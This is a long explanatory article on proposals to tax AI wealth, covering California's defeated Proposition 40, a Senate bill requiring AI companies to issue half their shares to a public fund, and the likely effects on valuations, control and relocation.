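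If the owners owe the levy instead, as under Proposition 40, they would together have to sell about as many shares as Anthropic sold in its flotation. They would also owe income tax on their gains when they sold. Walczak estimates that Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, would owe $8.5 billion under Proposition 40 and a further $5 billion in tax on the shares sold to pay it. Huang would have paid some of that $5 billion on a later sale anyway, but under US law nobody pays income tax on the gain in shares that their owner holds until death.

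Buyers who know that owners have to sell can hold out for a lower price, while the owners' tax bill stays the same. Proposition 40 values wealth on 31 December 2026, and the first payment is due the following April. Ball and Sutherland worry most about founders of fast-growing companies that won't pay dividends for years, because these founders could lose control if they sell shares.

Paying by instalments reduces the pressure to sell. Proposition 40 allows five equal yearly payments, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance. On an $87.5 billion bill, each payment would be $17.5 billion and the charges would add about $13 billion. Instalments are still attractive to anyone who expects to earn more than 7.5% a year by keeping the money invested. For an investor who expects 20% a year, the payments and charges together have a present value of only about $72 billion.

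Instalments don't protect anyone from a collapse in value. Suppose a company owes $87.5 billion on a value of $1.75 trillion, pays the first instalment, and then loses 80% of its value. It still owes $70 billion, a fifth of its new value, plus charges. Its shareholders bear the loss unless the company goes bankrupt, in which case the government may never receive the rest. If the levy falls on owners personally, a founder who borrowed against the same shares could owe more than they have. The government could avoid this by reducing the bill when the price falls, but it would then bear part of the investors' losses without receiving any of the gain when the price rises.

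### Ways to avoid a valuation

A levy paid in shares avoids most of these problems, because the government can take a tenth of a company without knowing what it is worth. Bearer-Friend stressed this advantage in the interview with Tax Notes, and the Senate bill also relies on it. If a company has several kinds of shares, a tenth of the ordinary shares may be worth much less than a tenth of the preferred ones, so Bearer-Friend suggests taking the same fraction of every kind. The government may still need valuations to decide which companies are large enough to owe the levy.

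Galle and colleagues think it is politically risky for a government to hold shares in companies. Officials would have to decide when to sell, and regulators might go easy on a company whose shares the government hoped to sell at a high price. California's constitution also forbids the legislature to make the state a shareholder in a company. Galle and colleagues instead propose a notional stake, which they call an unliquidated tax reserve account. The government records a claim to a percentage of whatever the owner eventually gets for an asset, but receives no shares or votes.

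Suppose a founder faces a 5% levy on a stake in a private laboratory that could be worth anywhere from $10 billion to $30 billion. The founder gives the government a claim on 5% of the stake and pays nothing for now. If the stake later sells for $50 billion, the government gets $2.5 billion, and if it sells for $1 billion, the government gets $50 million. Waiting doesn't reduce the real cost, because the amount owed grows as fast as the stake does. An owner who expects a 20% return is in effect paying 20% interest, rather than 7.5%.

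Proposition 40 offers a version of this, called an optional deferral account, but only to people whose tax bill exceeds the value of all their listed assets. A founder of a private laboratory might qualify. Anthropic's founders would not if they still held most of their shares, because those shares are now listed and worth far more than 5% of their wealth. Walczak objects that if a founder with a deferral account moved to another state, California would keep its claim and take a share of any growth in value after the move. That is true, but California would also share in any losses.

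With a notional stake, the government may also wait decades for its money, while owners benefit from the asset without selling it. They can borrow against it, pay themselves a large salary, or have the company buy them a jet. Galle and colleagues would treat personal borrowing and most private benefits as partial sales and tax them immediately. They also expect owners who owe the government large sums to lobby for abolishing its claims, as heirs have done with the estate tax, and suggest requiring some payments in advance to reduce the temptation.

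Assets that owners give away or leave to their heirs have no sale price to use. Galle and colleagues would let the tax office name a value, which the owner could accept or reject in favour of a notional stake. This avoids lawsuits, but owners will tend to accept only valuations that are too low. Suppose a founder knows that a stake is worth $10 billion, and the tax office is equally likely to say $8 billion or $12 billion. The founder accepts the first figure and pays $400 million, but rejects the second and gives the government a claim worth $500 million. The government gets $450 million on average, a tenth less than it should.

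*How to Tax the Ultrarich* (Galle, 2026) proposes taxing owners when they sell and charging them for the delay. This avoids regular valuations, but it taxes gains over time rather than what people own today.

### Separating AI from the rest of Google

None of these methods determines how much of Google, Microsoft or Meta counts as an AI company. Bearer-Friend suggests that the law could require such a company to put its AI business into a subsidiary and pay the levy in the subsidiary's shares.

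The value of those shares would depend on prices that the parent company sets. Suppose Google moved its Gemini models into a subsidiary, and they helped its search business earn an extra $20 billion a year. The subsidiary would look like a fairly small company if the search business paid it $2 billion a year for the models, and like one of the largest in the industry if it paid $18 billion. Tax officials could compare these payments with what OpenAI and Anthropic charge their customers, but no outside customer buys quite the same thing. Google would also have to decide which researchers, chips and data centres belonged to the subsidiary, and it would have an incentive to leave out the most valuable ones.

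Some of these companies also own parts of each other. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so a levy on both would tax that stake twice unless the law allowed a deduction like the one France gave shareholders in 1945.

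## How a levy paid in new shares works: the 2026 Senate bill

Senator Sanders's bill would require Google to turn its AI business into a separate company within 90 days of the bill becoming law, rather than keep it in a subsidiary, as Bearer-Friend suggested. The new company would then double its number of shares and give the extra ones to a federal fund. After that, whenever the company issued a share to anyone else, it would have to give the fund one too.

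### Which companies would owe it

The U.S. Senate bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. OpenAI takes in that much in about two days. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI.

| Business | What the bill counts |
|---|---|
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| AI data centres | Sites that train or run AI models at scale, or that can draw over 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or very power-hungry racks |
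| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and the computers, network equipment and storage that contain them, for use in AI data centres or in training and running models at scale |
| Advanced robotics | Researching, producing or manufacturing machines that use AI to work with some independence |

An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, so today's frontier models are well above the limit. The Treasury would adjust the limit every year as training methods improved. If a new method needed only a tenth as many operations to produce an equally good model, the limit would fall to 10^24.

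The levy would reach far beyond frontier AI companies. Axios lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell. (The payment would be yearly, not monthly.) A large liquid-cooled data centre would count even if it were used only for weather forecasting. The $200 million test includes only receipts from the four kinds of AI business, added together across companies under common control, not money from all sources, as Reason claims. For example, a supermarket chain that sold $150 million of robots would owe nothing, regardless of its grocery sales.

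A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them completely. The AI company could not own or lend to a business outside AI, share directors with one, or be held by one. Microsoft's remaining business would therefore have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Read literally, the ban could also stop investment firms from owning shares in AI companies, because the bill doesn't define "held".

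Ninety days is very short for a separation. eBay took about ten months to separate from PayPal, which already operated under its own name. If a company missed the deadline, the levy would fall on "the separated entity", which would not yet exist, and the bill does not specify who would owe it. Separation would also cut Google's AI researchers off from its search profits, so they would depend on outside investors, as OpenAI's do.

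### What the fund receives

A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund, leaving its existing owners with 50% of the company. If it had several kinds of shares, the fund would get as many new shares of each kind as already existed, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would see their share of the votes halved. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's voting structure after the separation, Mark Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes would fall to 30.5%, and the fund would have 50%.

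The fund's stake could later rise above half, because buybacks don't reduce the number of shares it is due. Many technology companies buy back shares to offset the ones they give to staff. Suppose private owners hold 100 shares in a company and the fund holds another 100, and each year the company gives 4 new shares to staff and buys 4 back from private owners. The private total stays at 100, but the fund receives 4 more shares every year. After ten years it owns 140 of the 240 shares, or 58%.

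The penalty for handing over too few shares is severe. It equals the number of new shares that would give the government 60% of the company, minus the number the company has handed over. The drafters probably meant to raise the government's stake to 60%, but the bill adds the penalty to the original tax. For a company with 100 existing shares, a 60% stake would require 150 new ones. If the company handed over nothing, it would therefore owe 100 shares in tax and 150 in penalty, which would give the government 71%. If it handed over 99 shares instead of 100, it would owe the missing share and another 51, unless the usual exception for honest mistakes applied.

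By contrast, a company that failed to file a tax return would owe an extra $1 million (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*), a trivial sum for a company worth billions. To help the tax office find companies that don't file, business customers that buy more than about $25 million of AI products or services in a year would have to report the purchases and name the seller.

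### The cost of issuing more shares

The sponsor's U.S. Senate summary calls this a one-time tax, but the clause on new shares makes it recur. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion after the levy, so the fund and the private owners each hold $500 billion. It then sells new shares for $100 billion to pay for training a model. The investors who buy them will want shares worth $100 billion, and the company must give the fund the same number free. If the model adds G billion dollars to the company's value, the original private owners are left with

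(1,000 + G − 200) / 2.

This equals the $500 billion they started with only if G is 200. The model must therefore be worth twice what it costs.

If the company pays for the model out of its own profits, it issues no shares, and its value becomes 1,000 − 100 + G. The private owners' half is still worth $500 billion if G is 100. Borrowing gives the same result, because the company owes its lenders $100 billion. The table shows what the private owners and the fund gain or lose on a model that costs $100 billion.

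| Value of the model | Private owners, if the company sells shares | Fund, if the company sells shares | Private owners, if it uses profits or debt | Fund, if it uses profits or debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | −$75 billion | +$25 billion | −$25 billion | −$25 billion |
| $100 billion | −$50 billion | +$50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $150 billion | −$25 billion | +$75 billion | +$25 billion | +$25 billion |
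| $200 billion | 0 | +$100 billion | +$50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $300 billion | +$50 billion | +$150 billion | +$100 billion | +$100 billion |

A model that cost $100 billion and was worth $150 billion would benefit society, but private owners would not want the company to sell shares to pay for it. The fund would want the company to sell shares even if the model were worth only $50 billion. Directors representing the fund and those representing private owners could therefore disagree about whether to raise money, even if they agreed about what the model was worth.

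These results follow from the bill's text if new investors know about the free shares and pay a fair price, the company's other business is unaffected, and it can borrow without much risk of bankruptcy. They ignore other taxes. A smaller levy would do less damage. If the fund took a fraction t of the company and of every later share issue, a project paid for with new shares would have to be worth 1 / (1 − t) times its cost. At 10%, a model that cost $100 billion would have to be worth about $111 billion.

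Without the clause, a company could sell its old owners 200 more shares for a token price, cutting the fund's stake from half to a quarter. But when a company sells shares at a fair price, the fund doesn't need free ones to preserve the value of its stake. After a $100 billion sale without free shares, the fund would own 45.5% of a company worth $1,100 billion. It would have a smaller share of the votes, but its stake would still be worth $500 billion. Congress could therefore require free shares only when a company issued new ones below their market value, if it was willing to let the public's share of the votes fall.

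For a company that issues shares regularly, the clause works much like an annual wealth tax. If the company in the example issues new shares worth 3% of its value, or $30 billion, it also gives the fund $30 billion in shares. This costs the private owners $15 billion, or 3% of their $500 billion, and the other half of the cost falls on the fund's own holding. The private owners lose another 3% each year that the company issues shares at the same rate.

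Large companies can often pay for new projects from profits, but OpenAI can't. If Anthropic had sold its $81 billion of shares in November under the bill's rules, it would have had to give the fund another $81 billion of shares. Companies that can't fund projects from profits would borrow more, which is dangerous for a business still losing money. They might also design loans whose interest rises with profits, because for corporations the bill counts only stock as equity. The tax office would then have to decide which loans were really shares.

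The bill would also make it more expensive to pay staff in shares. If an engineer received $1 million in shares, the fund would receive the same amount, so the engineer's work would have to be worth $2 million for the private owners to break even, compared with $1 million if the company paid cash. The rule also covers awards that a company promises before the bill becomes law but hands over afterward. A $1 million award would lose about half its value in the initial levy. To make up the employee's loss, the company would have to issue another $1 million of shares, half of them to the fund.

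### Incentives near $200 million

A company with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Suppose a start-up just below the threshold is worth $3 billion. If growing past the threshold raised its value to $5 billion, its owners would keep only $2.5 billion, so they would do better to turn customers away. They would grow only if growth at least doubled the company's value.

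Very fast-growing companies would cross the threshold anyway, though they might delay a product or offer it free for a while. A laboratory with no sales would owe nothing, even if investors valued it at $30 billion. Splitting a company in two would not help it stay below the threshold if the same people controlled both halves, because the bill would add the two halves' receipts together.

A start-up could avoid the levy by selling itself to a large AI company that has already paid it. Suppose the start-up will be worth $6 billion once it has grown, so its owners would keep $3 billion after the levy. If the larger company bought it for $5 billion in cash, no new shares would be due. The start-up's owners would be $2 billion better off, and the buyer would gain $1 billion. The fund, as half-owner of the buyer, would gain $500 million from the purchase instead of receiving $3 billion in shares.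 The bill therefore gives successful start-ups a reason to sell themselves to the large companies it is supposed to restrain, although competition authorities might block some of these sales.

### Whether the fund would be worth $7 trillion

Senator Bernie Sanders's office bases its $7 trillion estimate on the companies' current values but does not list the companies. If the fund's half is worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion in total. In June 2026 OpenAI was worth $850 billion and Anthropic, according to the Associated Press (2026), $965 billion, so half of both comes to about $0.9 trillion. The other $6.1 trillion would have to come from companies like Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which feature less in the debate than the laboratories do, and would depend on how much of each company counted as AI. The total is possible, since Nvidia alone was worth over $4 trillion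 at the end of 2025.

The bill would also affect the company valuations it relies on. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that it would lower them, and Reason magazine agrees. Separating a company's businesses in 90 days would change what the whole company is worth, and so would making new shares twice as expensive to issue, though giving half the shares to the public would not by itself. Nobody has a good estimate of the total effect. If valuations fell by 30%, the fund would start with $4.9 trillion.

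A payment of $1,000 to everyone would use about $335 billion of the planned $350 billion a year and leave little for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions. If the fund held $4.9 trillion, the payment could be at most about $730 per person. Congress would also have to approve the spending every year, so nobody would have a right to the money.

### Where the yearly payment would come from

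The fund would own shares but receive no cash when it was set up. Before Sanders published the bill, Reason (2026) pointed out that Norway and Alaska put oil and gas revenue into their funds. That cash let them buy many kinds of investment. The bill's fund would begin with shares in a single industry. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, asks how the government would earn income from companies that are growing fast and need cash themselves.

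Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. But a company that pays a dividend has to pay it on private shares too. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, roughly as much as all S&P 500 companies pay now. Most large technology companies pay dividends of less than 1% of their value. A 5% dividend would cost OpenAI $42.5 billion, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI would have to borrow the money or sell shares, and if it sold shares, it would have to give the fund more shares too.

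The fund could instead sell some of its shares. The bill provides only that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, although Roll Call and Axios both report that it forbids sales. The bill also places any "gain" from the shares in the fund, which suggests that its drafters expected some sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose article inspired the bill, think that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing its influence, and that the government could also borrow against the shares.

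They are probably right about small sales. But Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that if companies pay no dividends, each sale reduces the public's stake until nothing is left to sell. A fund that sold 5% of its shares every year would go from owning half of each company to 30% in ten years. It would also need buyers for about $350 billion of AI shares a year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its flotation.

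When reporters asked what would happen if the companies kept making no profit, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens." *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) quotes him adding that the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." Sanders is right that the government would not lose money it had invested. His office also says that the companies, rather than the government, would bear any losses, but a fall in share prices would hurt every shareholder, including the fund. If prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and could pay each person only about $520.

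Avi-Yonah compares the bill with a proposal from the economist Dean Baker, who wanted companies to give the government shares instead of paying corporate tax. Under Baker's proposal, the government would own 21% of each company, matching today's tax rate. Sanders's bill would keep the corporate tax as well. From $100 of profit, the government would take $21 in tax, and the fund would own half of the remaining $79. The public's total claim would be $60.50, before any tax that private owners paid on their dividends.

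### Who would control the companies

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from seven lists, four drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three by the Speaker of the House. The Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in the AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and they could not join one for five years after leaving.

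Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, whose independence protects it from political pressure. But the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, while the commissioners would serve unstaggered five-year terms, so most could leave at about the same time. The commission would also have to recruit staff to manage trillions of dollars while paying them government salaries of less than $200,000.

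On the Senate floor, Sanders promised the public equal representation on each company's board, according to the Congressional Record's *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill may give the public more than that, because it requires the commission to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. In a typical contested election at an American company, the candidates with the most votes win. With half the votes, the fund could fill every seat unless almost all the other shareholders voted for the same rival candidates. If Sanders wants equal representation, he should add a limit to the bill on how many directors the fund can elect.

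The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. The American Action Forum notes that other directors who voted with them would have the same protection. It fears that the other directors would defer to the fund's directors to avoid government retaliation, and that suppliers would put more effort into their relationship with the White House than into their products.

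A company can give up some profit and remain solvent, as many state-owned companies do. Reason therefore goes too far in arguing that the bill defeats itself because a company that acts against its own financial interests will not stay profitable enough to support the fund. But investors would still expect to lose some of their return and would pay less for new shares. If they expected the public directors to give up a tenth of a new model's value, the model in the earlier example would have to be worth about $222 billion, instead of $200 billion, for private owners to break even.

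Giving up profit is part of Sanders's aim. He told Roll Call and other reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job losses, and that their decisions would be accountable to the public, unlike the companies' decisions today. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts this. He told The Center Square that the technology companies' current leaders would stay in control and that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating them. He would rather tax the companies and have the government build its own AI system.

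Leddy reports a similar objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The government already buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, and DeHaven argues that it could not do this neutrally as a part-owner. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds that the public might end up paying for failing companies that the government partly controlled.

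Avi-Yonah also worries that voters would blame the government for any harm its companies caused, but he would still give it more control over them. He proposes a "golden share", a single share with special powers such as a veto over major decisions. The US government already has one in US Steel. A golden share would bring in no money, but it would let the government block a dangerous decision without making companies give away a share for each one they sell. If supporters mainly want control, this would be a much cheaper way to get it.

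### Support and prospects

The idea is more popular with the public than in Congress. Schena cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. But the bill has stalled in committee, and Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Munis reports that Altman told Sanders he agreed the public should own part of the AI companies but could not support a 50% stake. Sanders has dismissed the idea of companies giving back 5% of their profits as an attempt to buy off the public. The two men could compromise on a smaller stake, which would also reduce the cost of issuing new shares. If Sanders reintroduces the bill in January, he could also correct the penalty and explain what happens to a company that misses the separation deadline.

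## Whether owners, companies and laboratories would leave

To try to avoid an expected levy, an owner can move house, a company can change its legal home, an investor can put money into other firms, and a laboratory can move its researchers and computers. These are separate decisions, though news reports often describe them all as an exodus. Under most levies, only one or two of them would reduce the amount owed.

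| Departure | State levy on resident owners | Federal levy paid in a company's new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Owner moves home | Escapes, if the move is complete by the residence date | Doesn't help, because dilution reaches every shareholder |
| Company changes its legal home | Doesn't help | Escapes, unless an exit rule applies |
| Investor buys other firms instead | Doesn't help if the levy covers most kinds of wealth | Escapes, if those firms don't owe the levy |
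| Laboratory moves staff and computers | Doesn't help | Helps only if the company's legal home moves too |

### California's tax on billionaires

In October 2025, a Californian health workers' union filed the ballot measure that became Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. The tax would have excluded most real estate and pensions, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care, according to *Proposition 40* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's neutral budget adviser. The rate would have risen gradually from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion.

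The drafters tried to prevent departures by tying the tax to residence in California on 1 January 2026, five weeks after the final text appeared and ten months before the vote. The economist Gabriel Zucman, quoted by TaxProf Blog, said that billionaires no longer had a financial reason to leave, because "You're going to pay the same amount either way."

That was true of this tax for anyone still living in the state on 2 January. But the residence date came eleven weeks after the filing, and some people left in that time. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the investor Peter Thiel left for Miami. Don Hankey, who made a fortune in car loans, went to Las Vegas, and Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, went to Texas. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, counted six public departures before the date, by people worth $536 billion in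 total.

Lists of departures are not very reliable. City Journal included Mark Zuckerberg among the billionaires who had reportedly left, but he was still running Meta from Silicon Valley. In October, he and Meta made a deal to keep him in California (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns*, 2026). *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he promised to stay for eight years and that Meta would help him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, opposed the tax but also stayed (Burleigh, *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California*, 2026).

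On 3 November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026) puts billionaires' spending against it at $378 million, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Brin alone gave over $100 million. His tax bill would probably have exceeded $10 billion, so the donation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeat by one percentage point.

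On the day they rejected Proposition 40, California voters made higher income tax rates permanent for the top 2% of earners, so they did not object to all taxes on the rich (Croucher, 2026, *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*). The union plans another attempt in 2028, so people who left may not return soon.

### Why the revenue estimates differ

Before the vote, Boll, Saez and Zucman expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. A team led by Joshua Rauh at the Hoover Institution expected $40 billion, and thought California would end up losing money. Neither team was neutral, since Saez had helped design the tax and Rauh argued against it in public.

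Boll and colleagues start with the $2.3 trillion that California's billionaires owned in July 2026. They assume that owners hide or move a tenth of it, so a 5% tax on the rest would raise $104 billion. *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* summarises the Rauh team's calculation, which starts from an earlier estimate by the tax's supporters and makes larger deductions.

| Step in the Rauh team's calculation | Expected revenue |
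|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion | $109.5 billion |
| Remove three people who already lived elsewhere, and homes | $94.2 billion |
| Remove six people who announced that they had left before the date | $67.5 billion |
| Allow for people who left without announcing it | about $40 billion |

The first deduction explains little of the remaining gap because it mainly removes Oracle founder Larry Ellison, who left California in 2020, and Boll and colleagues now exclude him too.

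The second deduction depends mostly on Page and Brin, who together owned almost a quarter of the wealth in question. Buying a house in Florida does not end a person's tax residence in California, because officials also consider where the person works, where their family lives and even where they see a doctor. Boll and colleagues think Page might have left in time, but Brin probably did not, because he reportedly spent half his time in California and still worked at Google's offices there. Boll and colleagues' estimate falls to $89 billion if Page, Thiel, Hankey and Kalanick all escaped the tax.

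*California turns up heat on billionaires who fled its wealth tax* (Once, 2026) reported that in July the state was preparing to audit people who said they had left. The Rauh team expected owners to challenge the residence date in court because that date came before the vote. Voters defeated Proposition 40, so no court will have to decide who owed the tax.

The third deduction is the least convincing. To lower revenue from $67.5 billion to $40 billion, people worth $550 billion would have had to leave without announcing it. That is about 40% of the wealth that remained after the public departures. If Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia stayed, the people who left unannounced would have had to own more than half of the wealth not held by those two. Some billionaires probably left quietly, but journalists follow the richest ones closely.

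Rauh's later estimate of about $30 billion in revenue, in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh 2026), relies on a different argument. Jaros and Rauh subtracted public departures, which they put at 28.6% of the taxable wealth, and then reduced the remaining revenue for the chance that courts would strike down the tax. Much of the gap in October therefore came from the legal risk rather than from how many people had moved.

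The evidence on who left suggests that the tax would have raised between $67.5 billion and $89 billion if the courts had upheld it. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions", which is consistent with both teams' estimates of revenue after departures.

### Lost income tax

Billionaires who leave also stop paying most of their California income tax. Jaros and Rauh estimate that the state's billionaires pay $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion of it a year. *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall* (Lin, 2026) reports that Jaros and Rauh expected departures to cost the state $1 billion to $3.5 billion of that. Jared Walczak estimated a loss of more than $3.5 billion, according to *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* from CalTax, a taxpayers' lobby group.

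Boll and colleagues put the loss of income tax at $0.15 billion a year, or about $0.5 billion if Page, Brin and Zuckerberg left for good. They think the higher estimates wrongly assume that people pay income tax in proportion to their wealth. Page and Brin paid no California income tax on their Google wealth in 2019, 2020 or 2023, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. The four richest Californians together paid an average of $270 million a year, less than a tenth of what all the state's billionaires paid. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a loss of less than $1 billion a year.

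The teams also disagree about how long the loss would last. If the state loses L dollars a year forever and discounts the future at a rate r, the loss is worth L / r today. Boll and colleagues say that the Rauh team's first estimate used a rate of 1.5%, so each dollar of annual loss counts as $67. The table uses that rate to show the state's overall gain or loss.

| Revenue from the levy | Loses $0.5 billion a year for ever | Loses $1 billion a year for ever | Loses $1 billion a year for five years |
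|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | −$3 billion | −$37 billion | +$25 billion |
| $40 billion | +$7 billion | −$27 billion | +$35 billion |
| $67.5 billion | +$34 billion | +$1 billion | +$63 billion |
| $89 billion | +$56 billion | +$22 billion | +$84 billion |

The Rauh team first estimated a net loss of $24.7 billion, then raised this to $38.9 billion in the October update. Boll and colleagues object that a permanent response to a one-time tax makes no sense. If no second tax came, some of the people who left would return, and new billionaires would replace others.

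Rauh replies that nobody should believe the tax would happen only once, because the measure permanently removed a limit in the state constitution on taxing this kind of wealth. That is a fair reason to expect lasting departures. But any later wealth taxes in California would also raise money, so a calculation that counts people's fear of them should count their revenue too. However, people who have moved their families and businesses may stay away even if the tax never returns. Overall, the levy would probably have left the state better off, but by much less than $100 billion.

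### What annual wealth taxes show

Economists have mostly studied migration under annual wealth taxes. They usually measure how much taxable wealth, or how many wealthy people, a place loses when the tax rate rises by one percentage point.

Swiss cantons set their own wealth tax rates. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart et al., 2022) found that cutting the rate by one percentage point raised the wealth reported in a canton by at least 43% after six years. Tax records from two cantons suggested that people moving in accounted for only about a quarter of this increase, so migration raised reported wealth by about 10%. In Spain, Madrid charged no wealth tax when other regions did, and its number of wealthy taxpayers rose by 7.5% relative to those regions. Boll and colleagues translate this into an effect of 8% to 10% per percentage point of tax.

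People are less willing to leave their country. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) followed wealthy Danes and Swedes through reforms that included Sweden's abolition of its wealth tax in 2007. They estimated that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy residents by about 2% in the long run. Companies shrank after their owners emigrated, but too few owners left to affect the whole economy much.

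Norway raised its top wealth tax rate to 1.1% in 2022. The newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very rich people who emigrated that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Some of them might have left even without the increase. Norway's rules also made leaving attractive, because until late 2022 people who stayed away for five years could escape Norwegian tax on the gains they had built up before they left.

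How these results apply to a single levy depends on whether people expect another. For an owner who discounts the future at 5% a year, paying 5% once costs as much as paying 0.25% every year forever. At the Swiss rate of response, about 2.5% of the taxable wealth would leave. If people expected the levy every five years, it would be like an annual tax of about 1%, and 10% would leave. If they expected it every year, around 50% would leave. Boll and colleagues accuse the Rauh team of assuming an annual levy when it calculated how many people would move, while counting the revenue from only one levy.

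But a levy can also cause more movement than an annual tax of the same total cost, because a person can avoid it by living elsewhere on a particular date, while avoiding an annual tax means staying away for good. State estate taxes, which are paid once, at death, may be a better guide. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) found in *Taxing Billionaires* that these taxes reduced the number of very rich Americans in a state by 35%. Scaling down from the average estate tax rate of 8.25%, Boll and colleagues calculate that a 5% levy announced well in advance might drive away about 21%. They expect a smaller share of working founders to leave, because retired people can move more easily and have years to prepare for an estate tax.

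Averages like these are of limited use when two people own a quarter of the tax base. They may predict how a thousand Swiss millionaires will behave, but not whether Larry Page will move to Florida. They would be just as limited in predicting responses to a levy on the owners of AI companies, because founders own so much of the wealth.

A federal levy on owners would be much harder to escape than California's. American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and wealthy people who give up their citizenship generally owe income tax of up to 23.8% on the gains from assets they haven't sold. A founder with $10 billion of such gains would owe about $2.4 billion on renouncing citizenship, far more than the $500 million due under a 5% levy. A 50% levy would cost $5 billion, so renouncing before it applied could be worthwhile. Foreign investors who have never lived in the United States would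 owe no exit tax.

### Whether money left California

Start-ups based in California received a larger share of the money invested in American start-ups while Proposition 40 was on its way to the ballot, although the measure could also have driven investment away even without taxing companies. Their share averaged 47.7% from 2006 to 2024, and Boll and colleagues report that it rose to 60.3% in 2025 and 81.6% in the first half of 2026.

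A few very large investments in companies like OpenAI and Anthropic caused most of this rise, so it doesn't show that smaller start-ups ignored the tax. Some founders may have chosen Texas instead without much effect on the total. But investors who wanted a share of the leading laboratories evidently still put money into California. They had less to fear from Proposition 40 than from the Senate bill, which would dilute their own shares.

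### Moving a company's legal home

An American company can legally become foreign by merging with a foreign one, without moving its offices. Under current law, the combined company still counts as American for tax purposes if the American company's former owners hold at least 80% of it. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Ireland-based Allergan two days after the Treasury tightened its rules on such deals.

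The U.S. Senate bill contains a stricter exit rule for AI companies. A relocated company would still count as American if its former owners held more than half of it, by votes or by value. If a laboratory worth $800 billion merged with a European company worth $400 billion, the laboratory's owners would hold two-thirds of the merged company, which is below the current limit of 80% but above the bill's limit of 50%.

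If the European company were worth $1,000 billion instead, the laboratory's owners would hold only 44%. The combined company would still count as American if its top managers were mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. An AI company run from San Francisco would find it hard to avoid meeting this test.

An exception covers companies with substantial business in their new home country. Under the regulations that the bill cites, at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income must be there, although the Treasury could raise the threshold. A laboratory that only registered in Ireland would therefore still owe the levy, while one that moved a quarter of its operations there might owe nothing. The exception gives companies a reason to move real operations abroad, which would hurt the United States more than a move on paper.

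The exit rule would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the text does not specify whether it covers moves completed before then. It also would not apply to researchers who resigned and started a new company abroad with new investors, because that company would not have acquired the old one.

The bill is also unclear about companies founded abroad. It taxes "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI revenue and does not limit the tax to American companies or American sales. Under a literal reading, a French or Chinese laboratory that earned more than $200 million from AI would owe half its shares to the US Treasury, even if it had no American customers.

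Courts would probably not read the levy as covering every foreign company, because they usually assume that American laws apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A levy that covered every foreign company would also hardly need an exit rule. The Treasury might be able to enforce the levy against a foreign company's American subsidiary, but it could not easily force a company in Paris to issue new shares. Congress could instead make paying the levy a condition of selling AI in the United States, which would be easier to enforce but might provoke other countries to do the same to American companies. If Congress exempted foreign companies, founders would have a strong reason to start new laboratories abroad.

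### Moving researchers

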